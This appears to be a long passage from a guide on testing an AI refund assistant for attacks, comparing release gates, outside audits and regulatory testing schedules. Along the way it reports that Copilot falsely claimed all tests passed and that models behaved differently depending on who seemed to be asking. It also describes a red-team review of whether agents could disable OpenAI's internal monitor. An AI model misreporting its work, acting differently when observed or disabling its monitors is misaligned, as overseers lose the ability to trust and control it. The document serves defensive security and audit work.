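When someone is choosing between two methods, the overlap between their findings can matter more than the success rate of either. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, measured this overlap on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They applied four techniques: exploratory testing, in which people attack the system as their experience suggests; scripted testing, in which people follow a written list of tests; automated attack tools, which send hostile input to the running system; and code scanning.

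| Technique | Weaknesses found | More severe ones | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing by people | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Scripted testing by people | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Automated attack tools | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Code scanners | 823 | 142 | 822 |
| All four | 1,033 | 329 | 1,003 |

Only about 30 of the 1,033 weaknesses were found by more than one technique. Much of this low overlap is due to the code scanners, which shared only one finding with the other three techniques. The most useful comparison for a gate is between people and automated attack tools, since both attack the running system. The table implies that people found 198 weaknesses and the tools found 23, including 10 found by both. A team that used only the tools would have missed 188 of the weaknesses people found, though the tools also found 13 that people missed.

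The number of people probably widened this gap. Exploratory testing involved 62 students, far more than a company would hire, and 100 of the weaknesses they found were of one common type. The speeds are also uncertain. In a separate exercise with smaller student teams, exploratory testing found 2.22 weaknesses an hour and automated attack tools found 0.55, but an earlier study, which Elder and colleagues set out to repeat, had found automated tools faster. They suspect that part of the difference comes from how weaknesses were counted, because their own tools raised about 34 alerts for each distinct weakness.

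OpenMRS also isn't an AI system, and its developers didn't write the attack tools for it. The shop's tests are specific to its assistant and include attacks that worked in the past, so the gate should find more of what an auditor finds than those tools did. But the overlap was small because a tool finds what its rules describe while people follow up whatever looks odd, and that probably applies to AI too. The study therefore gives some support for using both methods, but it can't show how much an audit would add to the shop's gate.

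### Auditing the gate itself

An auditor can also examine the gate, which the gate can't do for itself. The shop's auditors might divide the work like this:

| Part of the gate | What the auditors do | A problem they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Compare the tests with the attackers' goals and entry points | No test puts an attack in an order note |
| Pass marks | Read the history of the file that sets them | Someone relaxed a limit the day before a release |
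| Overrides and corrected verdicts | Read the conversations behind them | Staff relabelled real successes as false alarms |
| Coverage | Match every live version to a test result | An employee edited the live prompt directly |

The coverage check might have caught an edit like the unauthorised one to Grok's prompt. It works best when auditors check every change. If five of the shop's 104 changes in a year bypassed the gate and the auditors check 20 of the 104 at random, they have a 34% chance of missing all five (84/104 × 83/103 × 82/102 × 81/101 × 80/100). A short program can compare all 104 changes with the gate's records. The auditors should get the list of changes from the live system's own logs, because changes that bypassed the gate won't appear in the gate's records.

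Other checks need human judgement, so auditors have to rely on a sample. They might read 100 randomly chosen conversations that the judge marked as failed attacks. If none contains a successful attack, up to 3% of such verdicts could still be wrong, by the rule of three. The auditors can also rerun some old tests to see whether they get similar results, and ask staff what happens when a release is late. Brundage and colleagues include both kinds of check at level 2, where auditors compare written policy with actual practice and look for evaluations that the company chose because they made it look good.

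In 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine an internal safety check in a similar way. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that watches OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They had access to the company's code, the monitor's prompts and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and whether an agent could disable it. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. Auditors of a deployment gate can similarly check which releases go through it and who can switch it off.

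### How long a finding stays valid

A common objection to periodic audits is that the report describes a version that no longer exists. This will soon be true of any report on the refund assistant, and large developers have the same problem. Rein and Kaufman's findings cover OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and the company was already changing it during the exercise.

Brundage and colleagues accept the objection and propose different schedules for things that change at different speeds. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and incident response about once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, such as the system's configuration and behaviour.

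A yearly audit can still be useful to a team that releases twice a week if it examines the release gate, because an audit of the gate stays useful for longer than an audit of the assistant. A finding that 500 attacks failed in March may be out of date after the next prompt edit, while a finding that nobody can edit the live prompt outside the pipeline holds until someone changes the permissions. However, an audit of the gate gives only indirect evidence about later versions of the assistant, because a well-run gate can still have poor tests.

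The proposal also requires each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If a condition changes significantly, the certificate is automatically downgraded until auditors have reviewed the change. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on what counts as a significant change. Counting every prompt edit would keep the shop's certificate under review almost all year, but if only a new model counted, the late-parcel sentence could introduce a weakness without triggering a downgrade. Narrow conditions would help, because a new sentence in the prompt is no reason to doubt a finding about who can raise the refund limit.

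### Paying auditors and letting them in

The company being audited usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope for more work next year. This arrangement went badly in financial auditing at the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before collapsing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors do no consulting for the companies they audit, hold no shares in them and avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. They also want research into other sources of payment, such as insurers or a fund run by a regulator, but say there is little evidence yet on how well these work.

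The conflict of interest matters more when an audit finds nothing than when it reports a problem. If a paid tester reports an email that wins a false refund, the shop can send the email to a test copy of the system and check the result. A clean report is harder to check, because the reader has to trust that the testers searched thoroughly and left nothing out. The shop can reduce this risk by having someone outside the release team choose the auditor and receive the full report.

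Limited access can weaken an audit even if the auditor is honest. In January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models could only send prompts and read the replies. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and developers sometimes updated a model during the evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies and argues that auditors can do as little with a million documents as with none, and mainly need access to people.

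Auditors given close access may become reluctant to criticise a company's staff after working beside them for months. The model may also respond differently to auditors. Krywko reports on experiments by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, in which models changed their behaviour according to who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but answers to supposed employees of AI laboratories tended to be more cautious. An auditor should therefore send some tests from ordinary customer accounts.

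Several disputes in late 2026 were about who sets the terms of an audit:

- **Scope.** OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that one assessor, Apollo Research, planned to send six evaluators for four months. Its head of research then complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.
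- **Publication.** According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, a summary of a Reuters report, both companies sought control over what auditors could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI said its cuts protected confidential information.
- **Deadlines.** Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work.

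A company has good reason to leave the full details of an unrepaired weakness out of a published audit report, since they would help attackers. But readers can't tell whether a cut protects customers or the company's reputation. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, and publishing a shorter version. A small company can easily arrange the first part by having the auditors send their report straight to the owner.

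### Uneven quality and missing repairs

The quality of an audit also depends on who does it. In the earlier study that Elder and colleagues repeated, one person spent 15 hours exploring a medical records system called Tolven and found nothing. Scripted testing found 36 weaknesses in the same system, automated attack tools found 22 and a code scanner found 50. A company that had paid only for the exploratory test would have received a clean report on a system with dozens of weaknesses. The shop can check its testers by secretly planting a weakness in the copy they attack. If they miss it, the shop has reason to trust the rest of their report less.

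Accreditation could provide a more general check. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of public companies. The existing US body's inspections have repeatedly found auditors following checklists mechanically, which risks missing larger problems, so accreditation would set a minimum standard at best.

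Even a good audit improves safety only if someone acts on its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 outside evaluations of frontier models and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a new safeguard that the company linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, so the true share of neglected findings is probably lower. The shop can avoid this uncertainty by paying for a second visit in which the testers repeat every successful attack, and by recording when it received each finding and when the repair passed.

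## What laws and standards require about how often to test

The shop chooses to pay for a yearly audit of its assistant. Other companies must follow a schedule set by law or contract, and some adopt a voluntary standard because their customers ask for it. A date, a significant change or a release can trigger a test or review, and some rules require continuous evidence.

| Rule | Force | Who it covers | What is due, and when |
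|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary certificate | Organisations that develop or use AI | An audit visit every year, recertification every three |
| DORA | EU law | Financial firms | Tests every year, plus a simulated attack every three years for selected firms |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Large developers of frontier models | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | State law | Mainly the same developers | A review of the safety framework every year |
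| PCI DSS | Contract | Businesses that handle card data | A penetration test every year and after significant changes |
| EU AI Act | EU law | Mainly high-risk systems | A new assessment after a substantial modification |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Developers and operators of AI systems | Tests before deployment |
| FedRAMP 20x | Condition of a US government approval | Cloud services for federal agencies | Repeated automated checks |
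| FDA change control plans | US law, with non-binding guidance | Makers of AI medical devices | Agreed tests before each planned change |

None of these rules specifies how often to test a customer support assistant by attacking it. European and British data protection law comes closest to a general duty to test regularly, and it applies to the shop because the assistant reads customers' orders. It requires companies to test their security measures regularly where appropriate, but it doesn't define "regularly".

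### Yearly audits and reviews

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifying firm returns at least once a year to check that the organisation still meets the standard. The organisation must also assess its AI risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. The shop could decide that a new model is a significant change and a new prompt sentence isn't, if it can defend that decision to the certifier. Gate logs would be good evidence that the shop follows its own process, but the certificate wouldn't show how many attacks succeed.

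The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. These tests can take many forms, so those run as a deployment gate might count if someone independent of the developers carried them out.

Regulators also select some firms for threat-led penetration tests, in which testers attack live systems as real attackers would. These firms must be tested at least every three years, though a regulator can change the interval. A bank that changed its assistant as often as the shop does would release more than 300 versions between tests three years apart.

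Three US states have laws for the companies that train the most powerful models. Davis Polk notes that California and New York use the same thresholds, and Illinois uses them too. A frontier model is trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The laws concern catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so they don't cover false refunds.

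Only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty begins a year later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety requirements, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

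The audit must cover the release process, but it doesn't have to include an attack on any model. It covers the release process because the developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. If the developer commits to a release gate in the framework, the auditor has to check that the developer used it. Gate records are therefore evidence for the audit but can't replace it.

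California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require such an audit. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the California law as enacted on 29 September 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states, like Illinois, require large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year.

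Both laws also set a three-month interval for reporting, but neither requires companies to run new tests every quarter. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a large developer in California must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the same interval, but the state office must agree to any alternative.

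The California Legislature also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Illinois and New York have nearly the same rule, and they require large developers to summarise in the report their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

In both of those states, each large developer's framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has been substantially modified, so a point upgrade could require a report from one company but not from another. The criteria need not include security, so a rise in jailbreaks as large as the one Franco measured between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would count only if the developer had included it.

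### Tests after a significant change

Card companies require businesses that handle card data to follow PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, although it isn't a law. Version 4.0.1 requires internal and external penetration tests at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications.

The standard's examples of significant changes include new equipment, a different flow of card data and a change of outside supplier. The late-parcel sentence wouldn't normally count. A new model might, if it came from a new supplier and handled card data. But the shop's assistant may only send an order number to the payment software. If it never handles card details and can't affect the systems that do, the yearly test can leave it out. Gate results wouldn't replace the yearly test, because PCI's guidance describes penetration testing as a manual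 process that may use automated tools.

A company can therefore meet every deadline without anyone testing its language model by attacking it. In the master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) says that SOC 2 and ISO 27001 provide "no coverage" of weaknesses such as prompt injection. That seems too strong, since both contain general duties to manage risk that could lead a careful assessor to the problem, although nothing requires a less careful assessor to look for it.

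Jannawar's experiments also show why the kind of test matters, not just the date. Systems that resisted all 279 stored attack prompts failed within three to five rounds against an automated search that kept improving its attacks. Either method would satisfy a rule that requires only a yearly test.

Unlike PCI DSS, the EU AI Act bases the need for a new assessment on what a change does. Its strictest rules cover high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider of such a system must assess whether it conforms to the Act before putting it on the market, and again after a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

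Those requirements include resistance to attack. In the NCSC's example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, adding a sentence to the prompt could therefore be a substantial modification if it made instructions hidden in a CV much more effective. The provider might have to test the edit to find out whether the law required a new assessment. A gate would help, because it compares every edited version with the previous one.

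Between assessments, the provider must follow a written monitoring plan, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The Act doesn't say how often to test the system with attacks, but results from a gate or a nightly test would fit into such a plan.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so providers should check the dates in the amended text. The refund assistant isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the Act mostly requires the shop to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system.

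A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind the shop rents. Developers whose models pose systemic risks must evaluate them and carry out adversarial tests. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories promise to update their risk report on a model when they have reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold. They also promise to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. A minor upgrade by the provider may therefore lead to new tests, but an edit to a customer's prompt won't.

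### Tests before a release, and continuous evidence

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the closest thing to a general rule that AI systems need a security gate. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it too. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the standard builds partly on the British government's AI cyber security code, a voluntary document from January 2025 with much the same principles.

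The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company that both adapts an AI system and operates it, as the shop does, has both sets of duties:

| Event | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a system | Test its security first | Use independent security testers |
| Choosing a released model | Rerun evaluations on it | – |
| Making a major update | – | Repeat the security tests, as for a new version |
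| Adding or changing a setting | Review the threats and risks | – |
| Editing the system prompt | – | Record the change in a log |

A new model clearly calls for tests, but the late-parcel sentence is harder to classify. ETSI treats system prompts as part of a model's configuration, so the edit probably requires a review of the risks. A colleague could do that review by reading the sentence and thinking about how a thief might use it. The standard doesn't clearly require anyone to test the edited assistant by attacking it, because it only recommends retesting after a major update and doesn't define "major".

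Testing at a deployment gate could meet most of the standard's testing requirements, because the standard does not prohibit automated tests and only recommends independent testers. An organisation that also wanted to follow the recommendations would still need independent testers from time to time.

DORA has a binding rule about releases, but it applies to very few companies. Central securities depositories and central counterparties, which settle and guarantee trades in financial markets, must assess vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy any application that supports a critical or important function. The rule is vague about what the assessment must cover, so a scan for known software flaws might satisfy it even if nobody tried a prompt injection.

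OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers, gives more detail on what to test. Its AI Testing Guide describes tests for the application, model, infrastructure and data, and its AI Security Verification Standard lists requirements that a reviewer can check. Both are voluntary, and they are less useful for deciding how often to run a gate.

FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services, is moving towards evidence that is kept up to date. Its 20x route, introduced in 2025, replaces much of the written description of a provider's security with automated checks that produce machine-readable results. Under one of its security indicators, providers should run automated tests on changes before deployment, so pipeline results count as evidence. A prompt edit is plausibly such a change. However, the programme mainly covers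 areas such as access control, encryption and logging, and a provider could pass these checks even if its AI assistant accepted every customer's claims without verifying them.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a system closer to a deployment gate than any of these rules. A manufacturer must generally ask the FDA for authorisation again when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This slows updates to software that improves with new data. The manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. According to the FDA, a law of 29 December 2022 gave these plans a statutory basis.

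Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of skin and flags lesions that a doctor should see. It expects to retrain the model every year and to accept photographs from more kinds of camera. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the process works like this:

1. **List the changes.** The company describes a limited number of specific changes that it can test, such as support for certain new cameras. It also states how often it expects to make them, whether software will install them automatically and whether every device will get the same version.
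2. **Fix the tests and limits.** For each change, the company sets out the test data, measurements, statistical methods and acceptance limits. It might promise that the software will still flag at least 92% of dangerous lesions and clear at least 80% of harmless ones. Developers may not use the test data to build the model.
3. **Assess the risks.** The company considers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.
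4. **Get approval.** The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. It can ask for revisions, and if the two sides can't agree, the company may withdraw the plan and seek authorisation for the device alone.
5. **Test each change.** When a new version is ready, the company follows the agreed tests and compares it with both the original device and the last modified version.
6. **Release or stop.** If the new version meets every limit, the company can release it without another submission, keeping a record and telling users what they need to know. If it fails and the company can't resolve the failure, the company records the result and doesn't make the change.

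The current version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025, keeps the three-part plan of changes, methods and risks. A company still needs a new submission if a change is outside the plan or misses its acceptance limits (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan can have legal consequences. In its 2024 text, the FDA warns that doing so would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". The agency can then seek a court order against the manufacturer or seize the product.

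Several of these steps solve problems that the shop's gate also has. Comparing a new version with both the original and the previous one catches a slow decline, as does the shop's comparison with a fixed reference version. The FDA also asks how a company will keep improvements in one area from causing an unacceptable decline in another. The shop has to measure wrongful refusals alongside successful attacks for the same reason.

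The rule on retesting is stricter than in many software gates. The company may repeat a failed test only if it investigates the cause and finds that the failure had nothing to do with the specifics of the plan. The FDA also asks companies that reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about that data, which is the same risk as when developers tune a prompt until it passes.

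The main difference is who controls the rules. At the shop, two employees can relax a pass mark in an afternoon, and a manager can override a failure. A manufacturer generally needs the FDA's authorisation to change the plan, and the plan has no override. Someone outside the company has therefore judged the tests before a deadline or a disappointing result could influence the decision.

This works because the permitted changes are narrow. The shop's gate accepts any edit and relies on the tests to find problems, whereas a change control plan covers only the changes it lists. A plan for a device built on a language model might include specific kinds of prompt edits, such as new wording for a warning, and the tests for each. "Improve the prompt as needed" would almost certainly be too vague. Replacing a rented model with its provider's next version would also be hard to include, because the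 manufacturer can't describe in advance what the provider will change.

The FDA's tests also have a different purpose, which is to measure how well a device works on data that represent its future patients. Unlike skin lesions, attackers adapt to the software, so acceptance limits that a regulator approved two years ago might still be sensible for a diagnosis but badly out of date for a prompt injection. A security version of the plan would need to let the attacks change while keeping the limits and the decision rule fixed.

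## Comparing and combining gates and audits

Few of these rules stop the shop from deciding for itself how to divide its security budget. Suppose the gate has run smoothly for a year, and someone on the team proposes cancelling the outside audit. The argument is short:

1. The shop releases new versions faster than anyone can audit them.
2. A release can make the assistant easier to attack.
3. The gate detects this when it happens.
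4. When the gate detects it, the release stops.
5. The shop needs nothing else that an audit provides.

If all five premises were true, the audit would be a waste of money.

### Should the shop cancel its audit?

The shop makes 104 changes between one audit and the next, and large companies make far more. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed over a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) reports that the average firm made 35,000, or almost 100 a day. AI coding tools are adding to the volume. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its quality controls, including its testing and its capacity to roll back changes.

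The best objection is that auditors don't have to keep up with every version. The shop changes its prompt twice a week, but it may go years without changing who can edit the prompt. Its assistant therefore changes too fast for auditors to keep up, but the permissions and procedures around it don't. Some products also change slowly. A team that pins its model and edits its prompt twice a year would have more audits than releases if it paid for quarterly audits.

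The best evidence for the second premise is still *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, in which the overall attack success rate tripled between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The weak points also changed between models. Attacks asking for help with software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%, and Fable 5.1 had its worst result, 45.6%, on psychological manipulation.

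But these were changes of model, which the shop makes only four times a year, and Franco's attacker changed too. Ordinary software offers a rough comparison for prompt edits. In the FCA's data, 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of major ones caused an incident. At those rates, the shop's 100 edits and four new models would produce one or two bad releases a year. This is only a guess at the order of magnitude, because the FCA counted operational incidents in general, not successful attacks. Most releases probably don't change security, though some do.

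There is much less evidence that gates detect these changes. Neither Maiorano nor Bhardwaj recorded a gate stopping a release because it was easier to attack. Maiorano also set some pass marks well below the assistant's normal performance. The assistant usually completed 92 to 95% of its tests without a detected problem, but the pass mark was 80%, so a new version could have been 12 points worse and still passed. Maiorano set this mark low partly to avoid false rejections as the tests became harder.

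A gate's judge can also miss successful attacks. Franco read a small sample of replies that all five judges had called harmful, and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning before supplying what the attacker wanted. A judge that read only the opening would have counted them as failed attacks. Cost can also limit the tests. Franco dropped one of the four attack methods on Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive, and a shop with a tight budget could easily do the same.

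The shop can measure how well its gate detects regressions by planting some. Bhardwaj adapts this approach from mutation testing, in which developers deliberately damage a program and count how many of the faults their tests detect. For an AI agent, the damage might be a deleted instruction, a misleading tool description, an older model or irrelevant text in the context. If the shop plants 20 faults and the gate detects 12, its detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% interval of 39 to 78%. Real regressions may be subtler than planted ones, so the gate may detect a smaller share of them.

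The fourth premise depends on people as much as on software. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 6,819 code changes that AI agents had written and open-source projects had accepted. Among changes from the projects' most active contributors, 16.5% had failed checks and 11.2% had no checks. Among those from other contributors, the figures were 20.0% and 19.1%. In one case, GitHub's Copilot reported that all the tests now passed, but they didn't. After several more attempts, the developer accepted the change with two checks still failing.

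These were ordinary software checks, and some may have failed for reasons unrelated to the change. A project on GitHub can also choose whether a failed check blocks a change or only displays a warning. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay similarly lets teams set their pipelines to treat an inconclusive result as a warning. The premise is true only if the gate is mandatory and nobody can bypass it. The team has an interest in believing that both conditions hold, which is a good reason to have an outsider check.

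The shop still needs other things from an audit. Auditors can examine the gate, combine weaknesses in different parts of the business, and look for goals the team never listed. Some companies also need an independent report to satisfy a law or a customer.

The argument therefore fails to justify replacing audits, because that would require all five premises to be true. It is still a good argument for adding a gate, as long as some releases weaken the assistant and the gate stops some of those releases.

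### How long a weakness stays live

A simple model with invented probabilities illustrates how much a gate might add. Suppose a release at a random time between two audits makes the assistant easier to attack, and the weakness remains until an auditor finds it. Audits happen every *T* months, and each finds the weakness with probability *a*.

The average wait for the next audit is *T*/2. If each audit has the same independent chance of success, it takes 1/*a* audits on average to find the weakness. The first comes after *T*/2, and each of the other 1/*a* − 1 adds a full interval *T*. The average time live is therefore:

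*T*/2 + *T*(1/*a* − 1) = *T*(1/*a* − 1/2)

With yearly audits that find 80% of live weaknesses, a weakness stays live for an average of 12 × (1.25 − 0.5), or 9 months. A gate that catches a share *g* of regressions reduces their time live to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it multiplies the average by 1 − *g*.

| Schedule | Average time live |
|---|---|
| Yearly audits | 9 months |
| Yearly audits and a gate that catches 60% | 3.6 months |
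| Yearly audits and a gate that catches 75% | 2.25 months |
| Quarterly audits | 2.25 months |
| Quarterly audits and a gate that catches 60% | 0.9 months |

An organisation with yearly audits needs a gate that catches 75% of regressions to do as well as one with quarterly audits and no gate. The test with 20 planted faults doesn't show whether the gate is that good, because the interval for its catch rate runs from 39% to 78%.

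The model also shows the risk of cancelling the audit. A gate examines a release only once, so if it misses a weakness and the shop has no other way of looking, the weakness stays live until it is revealed by a theft or by chance. Without audits, this would happen to 40% of regressions if the gate caught the other 60%.

The weakest assumption is that auditors are equally good at finding what the gate catches and what it misses. A gate and an auditor may both find obvious weaknesses and both miss subtle ones. Suppose auditors still find 80% of weaknesses overall, but this consists of everything the gate would have caught and only half of what it would have missed (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%). For the weaknesses that get past the gate, *a* is then 0.5, and the average with yearly audits rises from 3.6 months to 7.2:

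0.4 × 12 × (1/0.5 − 1/2) = 7.2

Under the same assumption, the average delay with yearly audits and no gate would be 10.8 months. The gate shortens this by a third instead of 60%, because most of the delay comes from weaknesses that are hard to detect with either method. The shop therefore gains more from an auditor who works differently from the gate than from one who runs similar attacks.

Successive audits may not be independent either. If the same firm uses the same methods each year, it may miss the same weakness every time, and the true average would be longer than the formula gives. Changing firms every few years, or at least what they look for, is an inexpensive precaution.

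The formula applies to any repeated test, including the shop's weekly search for new attacks. If each search has only a 10% chance of finding a given weakness, the weakness stays live for an average of 7 × (10 − 0.5), or about 67 days, almost exactly the same as with quarterly audits that find 80% of weaknesses. Frequent tests can therefore do as well as less frequent but more thorough ones, provided that the searches vary enough for each to have a new chance of finding the weakness, since running the same search 52 times might find no more than running it once.

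### Two clocks

In the model so far, weaknesses arrive only with releases. They can also appear while the shop changes nothing, because attackers find new methods or get better AI models. Security tests therefore have to keep up with attackers as well as releases. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, seemed fully secure until its testers used a stronger attacking model.

Suppose the team doesn't change the assistant from January to June, and in March somebody publishes a new attack that gets models to accept false receipts. A gate that runs only at releases would test nothing during those months. Even at the next release, a gate that blocks only versions worse than the live one would let the new version through if both were equally vulnerable. The shop needs to learn about the attack in March and fix the live assistant, or restrict the assistant's refunds until it can.

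Rerunning the stored attacks on an assistant that the shop hasn't changed won't reveal the new method, but it can reveal a change that the provider made without notice. Financial firms have the same problem with suppliers. The FCA found that most firms in its review did not track changes made by third parties, and firms complained that suppliers often didn't announce them. The shop therefore needs to schedule tests with both the stored attacks, to detect changes in the assistant, and new attacks, to check it against methods that attackers have since developed.

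The search for new attacks doesn't always need to be deep. In Franco's tree search, about half of the successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round. A short search every week and a longer one for each new model is a reasonable compromise. The shop should also run a newly published attack on the day it appears.

### The cost of delay and outside approval

If outsiders find things that the team misses, the shop could ask them to approve every release. The main evidence against this comes from DORA, a software delivery research programme unrelated to the EU law of the same name. Its *State of DevOps 2019* used a survey to compare organisations by how quickly and reliably they deliver software. Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if a senior manager or an outside board had to approve significant changes.

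DORA found no evidence that such approval prevented failures. More approvals were associated with slower releases and larger batches of changes, which DORA links to higher failure rates. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be among the best performers.

Surveys can't establish causation. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so poor performance may lead to approval boards as well as result from them. The study also measured delivery in general, not resistance to attack.

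The FCA's review supports DORA's view with a different kind of data, firms' records of their changes. Approval boards passed over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes were still more than twice as likely as others to cause an incident. A high approval rate doesn't prove a board is useless, because teams may repair or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. But the FCA also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems.

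This evidence counts against having outsiders approve each release, but not against audits. A yearly auditor doesn't delay the late-parcel sentence or any other edit. But a slow gate could do the same damage as a board. If the gate took a week, the team would save up its edits. With a 1.6% chance of trouble per edit, a batch of ten has a 15% chance of containing at least one bad edit (1 − 0.984^10), and the team would then have to work out which edit was responsible. Repairs would also wait in the queue while thieves used the weakness.

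DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change, that automated tests catch bad changes early, and that only high-risk changes get extra scrutiny. It also says the normal process should be fast enough to use in an emergency. The shop's eight-minute gate probably meets that standard, but it still needs good tests. Google Cloud (2025), reporting on a later DORA study, says that AI use is still associated with less stable software delivery, and that a growing volume of changes leads to instability without controls such as strong automated testing.

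The shop should also avoid rewriting its gate every few weeks, because staff need time to learn any set of rules. In the FCA's review, firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had fewer incidents from changes than firms with newer arrangements, though this may only mean that well-run firms have less reason to reorganise.

### A schedule for the refund assistant

The shop could combine the gate, the scheduled tests and the audit like this:

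| Event | What happens | If the result is bad | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the prompt, a tool or a filter | The quick gate tests both versions | The edit waits | Head of customer service |
| New model | The full suite and an adaptive campaign test both models | The shop keeps the old model | Owner |
| Every night | The full suite tests the live version | Staff restrict the assistant or roll it back | Owner |
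| Every week | An attacking model searches for new attacks | Staff repair or restrict the assistant | Owner |
| Provider change or newly published attack | The full suite runs that day, with any new attack added | Staff repair or restrict the assistant | Owner |
| Every year | An outside firm attacks the assistant and examines the gate | The owner sets a deadline for each repair, and the firm retests it | Nobody |

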